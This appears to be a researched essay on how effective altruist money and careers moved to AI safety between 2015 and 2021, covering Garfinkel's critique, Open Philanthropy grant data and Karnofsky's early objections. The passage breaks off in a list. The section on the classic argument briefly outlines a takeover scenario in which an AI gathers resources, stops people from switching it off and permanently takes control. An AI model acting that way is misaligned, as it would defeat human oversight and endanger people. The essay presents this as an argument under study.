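# How fast effective altruist money and careers moved to AI safety, 2015 to 2021, and whether the written arguments came first

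## Effective altruism, AI safety and the charge that commitment came first

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of its main organisations, divides it into an intellectual project (working out how to benefit others as much as possible) and a practical one (acting on the results), according to the EA Forum's *Definition of effective altruism*. AI safety is technical, policy and strategy work meant to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Between 2015 and 2021, effective altruists moved a growing share of their money and careers into AI safety, and some of them later worried that the movement had committed to the field before anyone had written out a convincing case for it.

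Effective altruism's institutions are young. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance, set up the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. In Oxford, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 for people willing to pledge part of their income. In February 2011, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The two Oxford groups wanted to hire staff and needed an umbrella charity. *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* (MacAskill, 2014) lists the 17 people MacAskill thinks voted on the charity's name in December 2011. They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism", expecting the charity to be a legal shell with no public presence, but "effective altruism" became the name of the whole movement.

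Most of the money came from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Their foundation, Good Ventures, formed a partnership with GiveWell in 2011. The partners named their joint venture the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it began operating independently in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. Open Philanthropy was the largest effective altruist funder of the period, and it changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

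### Choosing among cause areas

Effective altruists usually compare broad problems, which they call cause areas, before they compare charities. The standard test has three parts: scale (how much good would solving the problem do?), tractability (how much progress does extra effort buy?) and neglectedness (how little are others already doing?). Multiplied together, these give the value of one more dollar:

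good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last factor can outweigh the others. Another $1 million a year increases spending by 57% in a field that spends $1.75 million a year, but by only 0.1% in a field that spends $1 billion. Karnofsky relied on this in 2016 when he applied the test to AI in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, calling the cause highly neglected in important respects.

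For many effective altruists, the scale of a problem depends on how they count people who do not exist yet. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Anyone who holds this view and thinks the future could contain astronomical numbers of people will rank an event that might end or permanently spoil that future above almost any other problem.

### The classic argument in outline

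The case that advanced AI could be such an event reached the movement mainly through two writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky made it in online essays and at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), gave it book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In plain steps:

1. People will probably build machines that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do, perhaps this century.
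2. Such a machine may go far past human ability in a short time, for instance by improving its own software, and so end up much more capable than anyone who might oppose it.
3. Intelligence does not bring good aims with it. The designers have to supply the goal, and human values are so intricate that the goal they write down will probably leave out something important.
4. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so the system would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
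5. Given its lead, it would probably succeed. Humans would lose control of their future for good, and might go extinct.

Bostrom illustrated the argument with an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, and with a factory AI that converts the Earth, and then more, into paperclips. In both stories the machine very competently pursues exactly the flawed goal its makers gave it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which later became the largest AI safety funder, discussed these examples in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in August 2015. They called the argument highly speculative but thought it plausible enough to prepare for, and they declined to endorse everything in Bostrom's book.

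### Where the movement stood at the end of 2014

AI was a familiar topic in these circles before they had a name. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalls that in GiveWell's first year he and Hassenfeld met people, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who told them about Yudkowsky's ideas and Bostrom's argument for prioritizing existential risks (risks of extinction or permanent ruin). Karnofsky associated these people with Overcoming Bias and its successor LessWrong, rationality blogs for which Yudkowsky wrote extensively. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" once in 2007, four years before the Oxford vote, though he later declined credit for coining it.

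Karnofsky found the subject fascinating but was not persuaded. No one with obviously relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views, which he took as a sign that strong counterarguments existed somewhere. In 2012 he published a long critique. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, both replied, and MIRI (2016) lists three more public exchanges with Karnofsky between October 2013 and February 2014. By June 2014 his guess had shifted, and he thought computer scientists were perhaps ignoring the problem without a good reason. Karnofsky, who would later direct most of the movement's money, had by then spent two years arguing about AI risk in public, mostly on the sceptical side.

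In July 2013, a week after the first Effective Altruism Summit, *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (Muehlhauser, 2013) divided the movement's work into poverty reduction, "meta" work such as career advice and movement building, the far future, and animal suffering, in rough order of size and visibility. AI had no heading of its own. It came under the far future, where the two effective altruist organisations Muehlhauser named were FHI and MIRI. MIRI had been one of eight organisations at the summit in the San Francisco Bay Area, along with GiveWell and Giving What We Can. It also ran LessWrong, where, by Muehlhauser's account, much of the movement's analysis and discussion took place. MIRI employed Muehlhauser, so he had an obvious interest in presenting its field as one of the movement's main strands, which makes his decision to place it third more credible.

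Donors also favored global poverty. In the first survey of effective altruists, sent out in 2014, the three most popular charities among the 813 respondents who considered themselves members were global poverty charities recommended by GiveWell, and MIRI came fourth.

All this counts against one popular history of effective altruism. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the academic journal *Radical Philosophy*, says the movement started with poverty and factory farming and produced longtermism later. That fits where most early donations went, but some founders cared about AI well before 2015. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had taken part in the seminars for *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, and Nick Beckstead, who also voted on the name in 2011, wrote his doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future. The history still has to explain why everyone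 else, including the big donor, followed so fast.

They were joining a very small field. Seb Farquhar, in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), put total spending on AI safety in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI. That would pay for about six researchers at the $300,000 a year he assumed for one in industry. He counted only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and left out mainstream computer science on verification and control, some of which may have been just as relevant. Still, his estimate is consistent with Open Philanthropy's figure of roughly $1 million a year for each institute's whole budget, since FHI also worked on other risks.

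### What Garfinkel said was missing

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI who worked on AI governance and still wanted people to go into the field, raised the worry in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), a talk at the London edition of EA Global, the movement's conference. He reported that about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants and only a small part of individual donations went to risks from AI, and that most effective altruists in surveys did not put AI first. But he was struck by the momentum behind AI. Career advisers often highlighted it, quite a few people had changed careers or were considering doing so because of it, and interest in it had become part of the community's culture. He wanted the movement to check its reasons before it committed more.

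Garfinkel started with the loosest argument in circulation, which is that the long-run future matters most, technology will transform it, and AI will probably be among the most transformative technologies, so people should work on AI. He accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows. A longtermist needs leverage, meaning an outcome that could still go either way and will then last. Electricity and the steam engine transformed the world, yet it is hard to say what someone in England in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go better for people today. On the cause-area test, the loose argument establishes the scale of the problem but not its tractability.

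More specific arguments did exist. Competition over AI might bring on a war between great powers, or early decisions about the technology might lock in for centuries. On war, he said, there had been too little research to know how worried to be. As for lock-in, history offers few examples that lasted and that anyone could have foreseen. That left accidents with advanced systems, where the classic argument belongs, and here his complaints were about the literature as much as the logic:

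- There was very little of it: *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays, and a handful of shorter pieces.
- Hardly any critic had worked through it point by point. Many AI researchers who met a summary of the argument found it implausible and moved on.
- Most of it predated the rise of deep learning, and it relied on abstractions such as "optimization power" and on toy cases such as the paperclip factory.

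Garfinkel also doubted that the toy cases matched real machine learning. In them, one system leaps far ahead of all others, which he saw no clear reason to expect. Designers build a powerful mind and then give it a goal, whereas in practice engineers specify the goal or the feedback first and the system becomes capable through training on it. The cases also emphasise how hard human preferences are to write down, although engineers had already trained machines to recognise faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can specify precisely either. He noted that he was not a technical researcher, and that technical people he had spoken to shared these concerns. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a friendly reply on LessWrong, said his most important point was that nobody both qualified and motivated was trying to refute the arguments.

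Garfinkel said he would worry most about what he called "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its stated reasons change. This may be a sign of motivated reasoning. When asked whether he had seen any, he said he had, to some extent, and gave himself as an example. Concern about accidents had drawn him in, and he now gave relatively more weight to instability.

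In July 2020, 80,000 Hours published *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview recorded about a year earlier. Much of it concerns the "brain in a box" picture, in which a single very general AI system appears in a world that contains nothing much like it. Garfinkel argued that people are less likely to be caught off guard if AI systems instead become more general gradually. One listener objected that even in a fairly gradual transition, a small jump might be enough to put one system in charge.

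In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online discussion he opened after the episode's release, Garfinkel wrote of the movement, "I feel that something went wrong, epistemically," though he wasn't sure what. He recalled that a few years earlier, its longtermists had thought the danger from AI was very high and very near, and had considered all existing criticisms weak. Views had since softened, but he did not think new evidence could explain all of the change, because many of the arguments for gradual progress could have been published a decade earlier, and some were.

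Others remembered it differently. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, said that he and others there had noticed problems with the classic argument all along, and Garfinkel agreed that good critiques went back more than ten years. A colleague wrote that the doom-laden consensus mostly did not match his memory. He recalled that by the summer of 2017 staff at key organisations were already saying that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, sided with Garfinkel. These recollections were offered three years or more after the events.

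Garfinkel never said that effective altruists should leave AI alone. In the talk he put AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above" most other areas, because they offered at least plausible ways to have a lasting effect and because, depending on how one counted, fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on them with the very long term in view. He thought no cause had a decisive argument behind it, though one could at least put a firmer lower bound on the danger from nuclear war and pandemics. In 2020 he was not confident that the movement had shifted too far toward AI. He said it might have made roughly the right decisions based on badly calibrated beliefs, which should still make people nervous.

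### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who complain that effective altruists committed to AI too soon may mean that money and careers moved quickly, that the move came before anyone had published a detailed argument for it, or that there were no good reasons for it. Any of these can be true while the other two are false.

Yearly totals of dollars granted, people hired and survey responses measure how fast the movement shifted. That speed doesn't show whether its reasons were good, because a movement that finds a strong case for supporting a field with half a dozen paid workers should move fast.

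Testing whether commitment came first requires pairs of dates. A commitment here is a datable decision to put money, careers or public recommendations behind AI safety. A written justification is a public text that argues for the importance of AI risk in enough detail for an outsider to check its steps. The lag is the time between them, positive when the commitment came first. If the justification is *Superintelligence*, every commitment from 2015 on has a negative lag, and the charge fails. But a researcher might have changed careers in 2016 because of worries about machine learning that involve no sudden leap by a single system. Bostrom's book is a poor justification for that decision, and the right text to date may have come out years later, or not at all. Justification drift is therefore a problem for measuring the lag, as well as for the community.

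Dates can't show whether the reasons were good. A donor can have sound reasons without publishing them, and Garfinkel thought many of the arguments that moved people were unpublished. A bad argument can also be in print for years before anyone acts on it. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours observed in EA Global's *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat* (2018) that the movement had shifted towards existential risk since 2012, even though its members had already known most of the arguments then. Readers could take this as a defence, because the arguments came first, or as a worry, because something other than argument must explain the timing.

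Garfinkel complained mostly about the quality of the arguments and how little scrutiny they had received. He knew that *Superintelligence* had been out for four years when he spoke, but he thought it unconvincing and under-examined. The charge that commitment came first is a stronger reading of what he said, and it needs evidence that he did not try to supply. One participant in the 2020 discussion suggested where to look for it, proposing that people ask how much money went to AI, how many people changed careers, and what the average effective altruist believed, rather than what had gone wrong with the community's thinking.

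## Grant records: how much money went to AI safety each year

Between 2015 and 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded about $216 million (in 2020 dollars) in grants that it labelled as work on AI risk. That averages $31 million a year, and annual funding trended upward by about $9 million a year. Two grants, one to the AI company OpenAI and one to a new policy centre at Georgetown University, make up about 40% of the money, so any estimate of how fast it grew depends on how those two are counted. Apart from one very large cryptocurrency gift in 2021, no other donor gave nearly as much over those years.

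### What the database lists

Open Philanthropy kept a public list of its grants, giving the recipient, amount, award month and "focus area" of each. The focus area for AI was "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". In July 2022, the website showed 107 grants with this label, but the downloadable spreadsheet showed three (Grilo, 2022, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*).

Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a tally of grants by the movement's main funders, had the same problem. Open Philanthropy had placed its AI label under a broader one, "Longtermism", and the download kept only one label per grant. Open Philanthropy made one AI grant of more than $13 million in March 2022, but a reader of the tally who used the download concluded that it had given AI just $1.8 million so far that year, less than a tenth of what a newer funder, the FTX Future Fund, had given.

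Open Philanthropy also applied the AI label inconsistently. On a later list, it put $885,000 for AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Its list of Metaculus grants shows $100,000 for an AI forecasting tournament under "Forecasting", but $532,400 for other Metaculus tournaments under AI. These sums are small. Community building is a bigger problem when deciding what counts as AI safety money, because Open Philanthropy labels it separately. Its support for 80,000 Hours counts as community growth, even though 80,000 Hours steered readers toward AI.

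Some grants are published late, and others never are. In a discussion under *Open Philanthropy's allocation by cause area*, a reader noticed that Open Philanthropy said it had given roughly $450 million in 2021 but listed only about $350 million. A staff member replied that most of the missing grants were made at the end of the year and had not yet been published. A few were unusual, such as a grant in two payments that would be listed only after the second. The list also gave no amount for Open Philanthropy's support of Impossible Foods, a meat-substitute company. These gaps don't change the AI total much, but they make AI's share of all grants look too large if the missing grants went mostly to other causes.

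The records remained public after Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name on 18 November, but they became a little harder to find in one place. In *EA Grants Database*, Foerster (2026) launched a website that gathers several funders' published grants. An early user noticed that it had no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own page for its animal welfare fund listed newer ones. Foerster fixed the gap the same day.

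### The trend from 2015 to 2021

Grilo added up the AI awards for each year, adjusted them for inflation and fitted a straight line to the seven totals. The line rises by $9.34 million a year. Extending it to 2025 gives a forecast of $105 million.

We can work back from that forecast to the size of the whole programme. Removing the 1.75% yearly inflation that Grilo allowed for turns $105 million into about $96 million in 2020 dollars. Subtracting $9.34 million a year for seven years gives about $31 million for 2018. A fitted line of this kind always equals the average at the middle year, which is 2018, so $31 million is also the yearly average for the period. Multiplying it by seven gives the total of about $216 million. Grilo's second forecast, $170 million for 2030, gives the same total.

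| Year | Trend in AI awards (millions of 2020 dollars) | Some awards of that year (dollars of the day) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 | Open Philanthropy's first longtermist grant |
| 2016 | 12 | |
| 2017 | 22 | OpenAI, $30 million; a three-year grant to MIRI |
| 2018 | 31 | AI Fellowship, 2018 class |
| 2019 | 40 | CSET, $55 million; MIRI, $2.7 million; AI Fellowship, $2.3 million |
| 2020 | 50 | AI Fellowship, $2.3 million |
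| 2021 | 59 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $11 million; AI Fellowship, $1 million |

(CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the policy centre at Georgetown. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The AI Fellowship supports young machine learning researchers.)

The middle column is a smoothed trend, and the actual totals varied widely around it. Grilo's error figures imply that the total in a typical year was more than $20 million above or below the trend, a large gap when the trend starts at $3 million and ends at $59 million. In 2019, the three awards in the table alone total $60 million, about 50% more than the trend for that year.

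The year-to-year jumps come from a few very large grants. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, first published in 2023 and updated in January 2025, puts Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant at $257,000 and its average at $1.67 million. The average is more than six times the median, which means a handful of recipients got most of the money. Someone in the cause-area discussion asked why AI funding kept expanding and then shrinking, and was told the cause was large grants to new organisations, "overwhelmingly CSET".

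The statistics on their own are weak evidence that there was a trend. Grilo reports "confidence of 90%" that the yearly amount grew, but this comes from subtracting a p-value of 0.114 from one, which is not what a p-value means. If there had been no trend, random jumps of this size would still produce a slope at least this far from zero about 11% of the time. As expected with seven data points, a standard 95% interval for the slope is wide, running from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million.

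Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant in 2015 and was awarding tens of millions of dollars to AI by 2017, so the money clearly increased. This section describes recorded grants rather than inferring a hidden process from a sample, so the wide interval is a less serious problem than it looks. It does prevent confident claims about the pace of growth or how much funding to expect in any single year.

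### Counting the OpenAI and CSET grants

Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million in 2017, to be paid over three years. Counting by award year, when the funder approved the grant, puts all $30 million in 2017, while counting by payment year puts about $10 million in each of 2017, 2018 and 2019.

They also give different trends, and the effect of any one grant is easy to work out. In a straight-line fit over 2015 to 2021, each dollar pulls on the slope in proportion to its distance from the middle year:

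effect on yearly growth = amount × (year − 2018) ÷ 28

The 28 is the sum of each year's squared distance from 2018 (9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9). Extra money in an early year makes growth look slower because it raises the starting point, while extra money in a late year makes growth look faster.

The OpenAI grant is worth about $32 million in 2020 dollars. Counting it all in 2017, one year before the middle of the period, lowers the growth trend by about $1.1 million a year (32 ÷ 28). Counting it as three payments nearly removes this effect, because the 2017 payment lowers the trend, the 2018 payment doesn't change it, and the 2019 payment raises it again. Switching from award year to payment year therefore raises the trend from $9.3 million to about $10.5 million a year. Deleting the grant has the same effect on the trend but also lowers the average.

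The $55 million grant to CSET (about $56 million in 2020 dollars) has the opposite effect. It came one year after the middle of the period, so it adds about $2 million a year to the trend.

| How the two grants are treated | Average per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both in their award years | $31 million | $9.3 million |
| OpenAI spread over 2017 to 2019 | $31 million | $10.5 million |
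| Without OpenAI | $26 million | $10.5 million |
| Without CSET | $23 million | $7.4 million |
| Without either | $18 million | $8.5 million |

Spreading CSET's money evenly over five years as well gives growth of nearly $11 million a year, with two of the five payments falling after 2021.

The choice affects the average annual total much more than the estimated growth in dollars. Every version has Open Philanthropy's AI awards rising by between $7 million and $11 million a year, but leaving out the two very large grants lowers the average from $31 million to $18 million. Annual growth is then 46% of the average, compared with 30% when both grants are included. Without them, the fitted line also falls below zero in 2015, which is impossible for a real total. This suggests that the rest of the grant-making sped up late in the period.

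A full series by payment year would also have to spread the other multi-year grants over their terms. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019, and those payments overlapped with the three-year grant from October 2017. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's $11 million grant in 2021 covers five years, so more than half of it would move to years after 2021, lowering the 2021 total.

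The award year is the right date for measuring commitments, but payments better show how much the field could afford in a given year. In 2018, for example, OpenAI was a third of the way through its grant, but counting by award year makes 2018 look like a lull between two very large grants.

### The other donors

In 2015 the biggest donor to AI safety was probably Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. That was more than five times what Farquhar thought the whole field had spent the year before, and about three times Open Philanthropy's trend value for 2015. AI safety money and effective altruist money only partly overlap, and a history of effective altruism could reasonably leave out Musk's gift, though a history of AI safety has to include it.

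FLI passes money on to others. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $412,252 from FLI. If any of that came from Musk's $10 million gift, a tally that adds his gift to MIRI's income counts that part twice.

The Long-Term Future Fund raises the same double-counting problem on a larger scale, because roughly half of its money came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese therefore subtracts Open Philanthropy's gifts to the fund before adding the two together. The fund pools donations and gives them out mostly in small grants, with a median of $25,000 for AI safety. McAleese puts its AI safety grants at about $10 million since it started in 2017, including about $4.3 million in 2023. That leaves less than $6 million for the years before 2023, or under 3% of what Open Philanthropy awarded.

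Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave both directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he mainly finances. The fund began making grants in 2019 and became the second-largest AI safety funder mostly after the movement had turned toward AI. By McAleese's count, it had given AI safety projects about $53 million, but about $30 million of that went out in 2023, so at most about $23 million was given in earlier years. The fund's grants to MIRI fit that timing. They totaled nearly $900,000 as of July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and $3.4 million on MIRI's own later list.

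MIRI also had loyal individual donors, who had kept it going before the large funders arrived. In the summer of 2015 it raised $631,957 from 263 people, according to Soares (2015), then its executive director. This was its biggest fundraiser up to then, and donors gave about $2,400 each on average. Several individuals gave more than $500,000 over the years. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave about $4 million. Together, those two gifts exceed the $15.9 million that MIRI says Open Philanthropy has given it in total.

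Grant records somewhat overstate how fast AI safety funding grew, and the bias is hard to correct. Databases include a foundation's $2 million grant but miss most $2,000 donations from individuals, such as MIRI's small donors. As giving shifted from individuals to a few foundations with public records, the databases captured a larger share of it.

FLI received $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, about three times what Open Philanthropy awarded to AI in seven years. McAleese leaves this gift out of the yearly chart, which is sensible because FLI did not have to spend it that year or on AI safety. But the same could be said of smaller gifts that these charts include. Including the FLI gift would make 2021 a huge jump in AI safety funding rather than a fairly ordinary point on a rising line.

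### Why the published estimates disagree

Estimates of AI safety funding for these years range from $9 million to well over $60 million, mostly because people counted different things.

| Estimate | Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar | 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by organisations explicitly working on existential risk from superintelligence |
| Farquhar | 2017 | about $9 million | The same |
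| Todd | 2019 | about $40 million | Open Philanthropy's database plus estimates for other donors |
| Ord | 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Spending on reducing risk from AI |
| Grilo | 2015 to 2021 | $31 million a year on average | Open Philanthropy's awards with the AI label |

Farquhar's two figures imply that spending grew fivefold in three years, or about 73% a year. But they cannot include even the first $10 million payment of the OpenAI grant, which is larger than his whole total for 2017. He left the grant out because of what he counted as safety spending, since OpenAI spent most of its money on building AI. Including or excluding the grant is defensible. Open Philanthropy thought it was buying safety when it made the grant, so the $30 million measures its commitment, but it is surely too high as a measure of safety research done.

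Benjamin Todd's *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, published by 80,000 Hours in August 2021, estimated that AI received about $40 million of the roughly $416 million that the movement gave to all causes in 2019. CSET's grant alone was $55 million, so Todd must have either spread it over several years or counted some of it elsewhere. Counting $11 million for CSET that year, OpenAI's last payment of $10 million, half of MIRI's two-year grant and the 2019 class of Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship gives about $25 million. Todd's figure lies between that total and the $60 million reached by counting in full only those grants that were awarded in 2019.

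Toby Ord gave his range in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. The range is wide enough to include both Todd's estimate and the trend line's value for 2020, and it is of little use for measuring growth.

McAleese adds up several funders and finds that the yearly total rose by about $13 million a year on average. That is higher than Grilo's $9 million because it includes other donors and runs past 2021, into years when Tallinn's fund and others gave much more. The count leaves out individual donations smaller than the headline gifts, ordinary academic grants and whatever AI companies spent on their own safety teams. McAleese guessed that the companies spent $32 million a year around 2023, by multiplying the estimated size of each safety team by twice a typical salary. The guess for academia was about $1 million a year, with a range from $220,000 to $64 million. The range is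 wide because the low end counts only academics tied to effective altruism, while the high end includes related work on topics such as making machine learning systems reliable.

Whether policy grants count as AI safety also depends on the definition used. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that the funder worries about AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, and that this need not involve superintelligence. A few narrow systems could be enough if, for example, governments used them to automate nuclear command and control. CSET belongs in the count by this standard but probably not by Farquhar's, and leaving it out removes the largest AI safety grant of the period from the total.

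Maule's series covers the whole movement by broad cause, with AI included in a longtermist category, so it is most useful for comparing causes. He sorted Open Philanthropy's 25 focus areas by his own judgement and left out about a fifth of its money, including grants for criminal justice reform, because it did not fit the causes he wanted to track. Todd kept every entry and added best guesses for donors who publish nothing. Maule told a reader that this is why his 2019 total differs from Todd's.

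Jacco Rubens revised the series in *Historical EA funding data: 2025 update*, and his numbers again differ from Maule's. He converted everything to 2025 dollars, which raises the figures for the early years, and kept the "other" grants that Maule had dropped. He also handled double counting differently. Open Philanthropy gives a lot of money on GiveWell's recommendation, and both organisations record those grants. Maule deleted them from GiveWell's figures, while Rubens deleted them from Open Philanthropy's. The movement's total should come out about the same either way, but Rubens's method lowers Open Philanthropy's total, which makes AI look like a larger part of its giving.

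Two other projects are better for checking individual grants than for yearly totals. Vipul Naik's donations database lists gifts by donor and by recipient, so a reader can follow money through an intermediary. The pseudonymous donor Larks reviewed AI safety charities one by one every year, and McAleese recommends the 2021 edition as an in-depth guide to the organisations and their funders.

### Growth in dollars and growth in share

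Open Philanthropy was growing overall, so more money for AI safety does not mean that effective altruists were choosing AI over other causes. If its total budget and its AI budget both double, AI still gets the same share.

Open Philanthropy gave about $260 million in 2019, according to Todd's figures, and recommended over $400 million in 2021, according to *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger, 2022). Based on the AI trend line, AI funding rose by half over those two years but stayed at about 15% of the total.

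That comparison uses the smoothed trend, and the actual shares varied more from year to year. In 2019, CSET, MIRI and the AI Fellowship alone would make up 23% of the total if one counts awards in full. If one counts payments instead, including OpenAI's last instalment, the share is nearer 10%. The 2021 share also depends on which total one uses. The trend value, about $62 million in 2021 dollars, is 14% of the $450 million the funder said it had given, but 18% of the $350 million it had listed when readers checked.

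The share must have risen earlier in the period. Open Philanthropy went from no longtermist grants before 2015 to a $30 million award in 2017. Garfinkel put the share at about 5% in 2018, before the CSET grant, and McAleese put it at 12% ($336 million out of $2.8 billion) for the whole record up to about 2023. These two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but together with the 2019 and 2021 shares, they suggest that AI's share rose until about 2019 and then stayed roughly level.

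Growth in global health funding is the main reason AI safety's share did not rise more. Open Philanthropy raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021 and $350 million in 2022, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. When the rest of a budget grows by $200 million, a cause that had 12% of the budget needs another $27 million to keep its share, which is about three years of AI safety's usual funding growth.

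Other donors were also giving more. GiveWell raised $293 million in 2020 and $595 million in 2021. Early in 2021 the blog Applied Divinity Studies asked why effective altruism had not grown since 2015, using money as its main measure. Within a year or so, new money had made the question look out of date, but that money went largely to global health.

Across the whole movement, Maule counted $2.6 billion in grants from 2012 to the summer of 2022, and about 63% of it went to global health. That is more than seven times what Open Philanthropy awarded to AI between 2015 and 2021. The breakdown for 2019 in Todd's estimate gives a closer look at a single year:

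| Cause | Giving in 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | $185 million | 44% |
| Farm animal welfare | $55 million | 13% |
| Biosecurity | $41 million | 10% |
| AI safety | $40 million | 10% |
| Near-term US policy | $32 million | 8% |

In the year of the largest AI grant of the period, AI safety received less than a quarter as much money as global health. It also received less than farm animal welfare, though it would have received more if CSET were counted in full.

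Large grants also distort the yearly figures for animal welfare. In 2021 Open Philanthropy made several to major animal groups that would pay out over two or three years, as a commenter on Maule's figures noted, so counting grants by award year overstates funding in 2021 and understates it in 2022. Maule nonetheless expected animal charities to get only about 5% of the movement's money in 2022, by a wide margin their lowest share since 2015. He attributed this to GiveWell's fundraising and the arrival of the FTX Future Fund. Growth in global health funding reduced animal welfare's share at least as much as growth in AI funding did.

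Sempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, charted Open Philanthropy's giving by cause and found global health in first place in most years. Funding for catastrophic risks rose from nothing before 2015 to second place in most years from 2017 on, and AI was usually the largest part of it. Judged only by its grants in 2021, effective altruism would still have looked like a global health movement with a big interest in AI.

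## What the largest funder wrote when it committed the money

Holden Karnofsky published his main reasons for funding AI safety in 2015 and 2016, before Open Philanthropy awarded most of the money. He argued at length that extremely powerful AI might arrive within 20 years. He wrote much less about how likely such AI was to cause a catastrophe, and he told readers that his key estimate depended on private conversations they could not check.

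### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky took the subject seriously long before he funded it. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he called the risks and upsides of AI enormous and said it was a shame that many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a good place to give, and he explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), posted on LessWrong.

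Karnofsky would have found the institute's case strong enough to justify investment if the only doubts had been about when advanced AI would arrive, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people. But he had three other objections.

The institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent machine a "Friendly" goal, one in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky wrote that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that such a goal was safe, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them as they go. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this.

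He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, a "tool" rather than an "agent." Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work this way by default, since nearly all existing software did, and he could find almost nothing in print explaining why it would not.

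His last objection was that the institute's theory would matter only if AI made a sudden jump. If specialised systems improved steadily instead, they might change the world so much that any theory written in advance would be useless. He saw a more than 90% chance that the institute's idea of Friendly goals would turn out irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless.

Some supporters replied that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would make the institute the best charity in the world. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of "Pascal's Mugging", the argument that a large enough benefit justifies pursuing any chance of it, however small. He noted that the institute's leading figures rejected this argument too. He also had complaints about the organisation, including a 2009 theft that cost it $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

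Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft. He replied that the complaints were generally either correct or wrong in ways the institute had not clearly argued in writing. This is good evidence that the written case had gaps in 2012, since Muehlhauser had strong reason to defend it. Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies.

Dario Amodei, Nick Beckstead and Cari Tuna also commented on the draft. Amodei became one of Karnofsky's technical advisers on AI, Beckstead later investigated grants to MIRI, and Tuna's money paid for those grants. So the people behind the later grants had seen the objections in detail.

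### A priority in March 2015 and a report in August

In January 2014, Open Philanthropy began a brief first look at AI risk, which it called a "shallow investigation". Staff interviewed three senior computer scientists that spring, then paused to wait for a conference on the subject organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In March 2015, soon after the conference, they named AI a priority within their work on global catastrophic risks, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). GiveWell published that page in August to explain a first grant of $1,186,000 toward FLI's research competition, and the report on the investigation came out the same month.

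Open Philanthropy's staff chose the cause about five months before they published a report making their own case for it. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes the report as a first brief look taken while deciding whether to prioritise AI. That description fits the investigation, but the staff had already decided when they published the report. The gap is small, though, and anyone who wanted the argument in detail could already read *Superintelligence*.

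The Open Philanthropy report relies heavily on other people's arguments:

- Bostrom supplied the main scenario, which is that of the classic argument.
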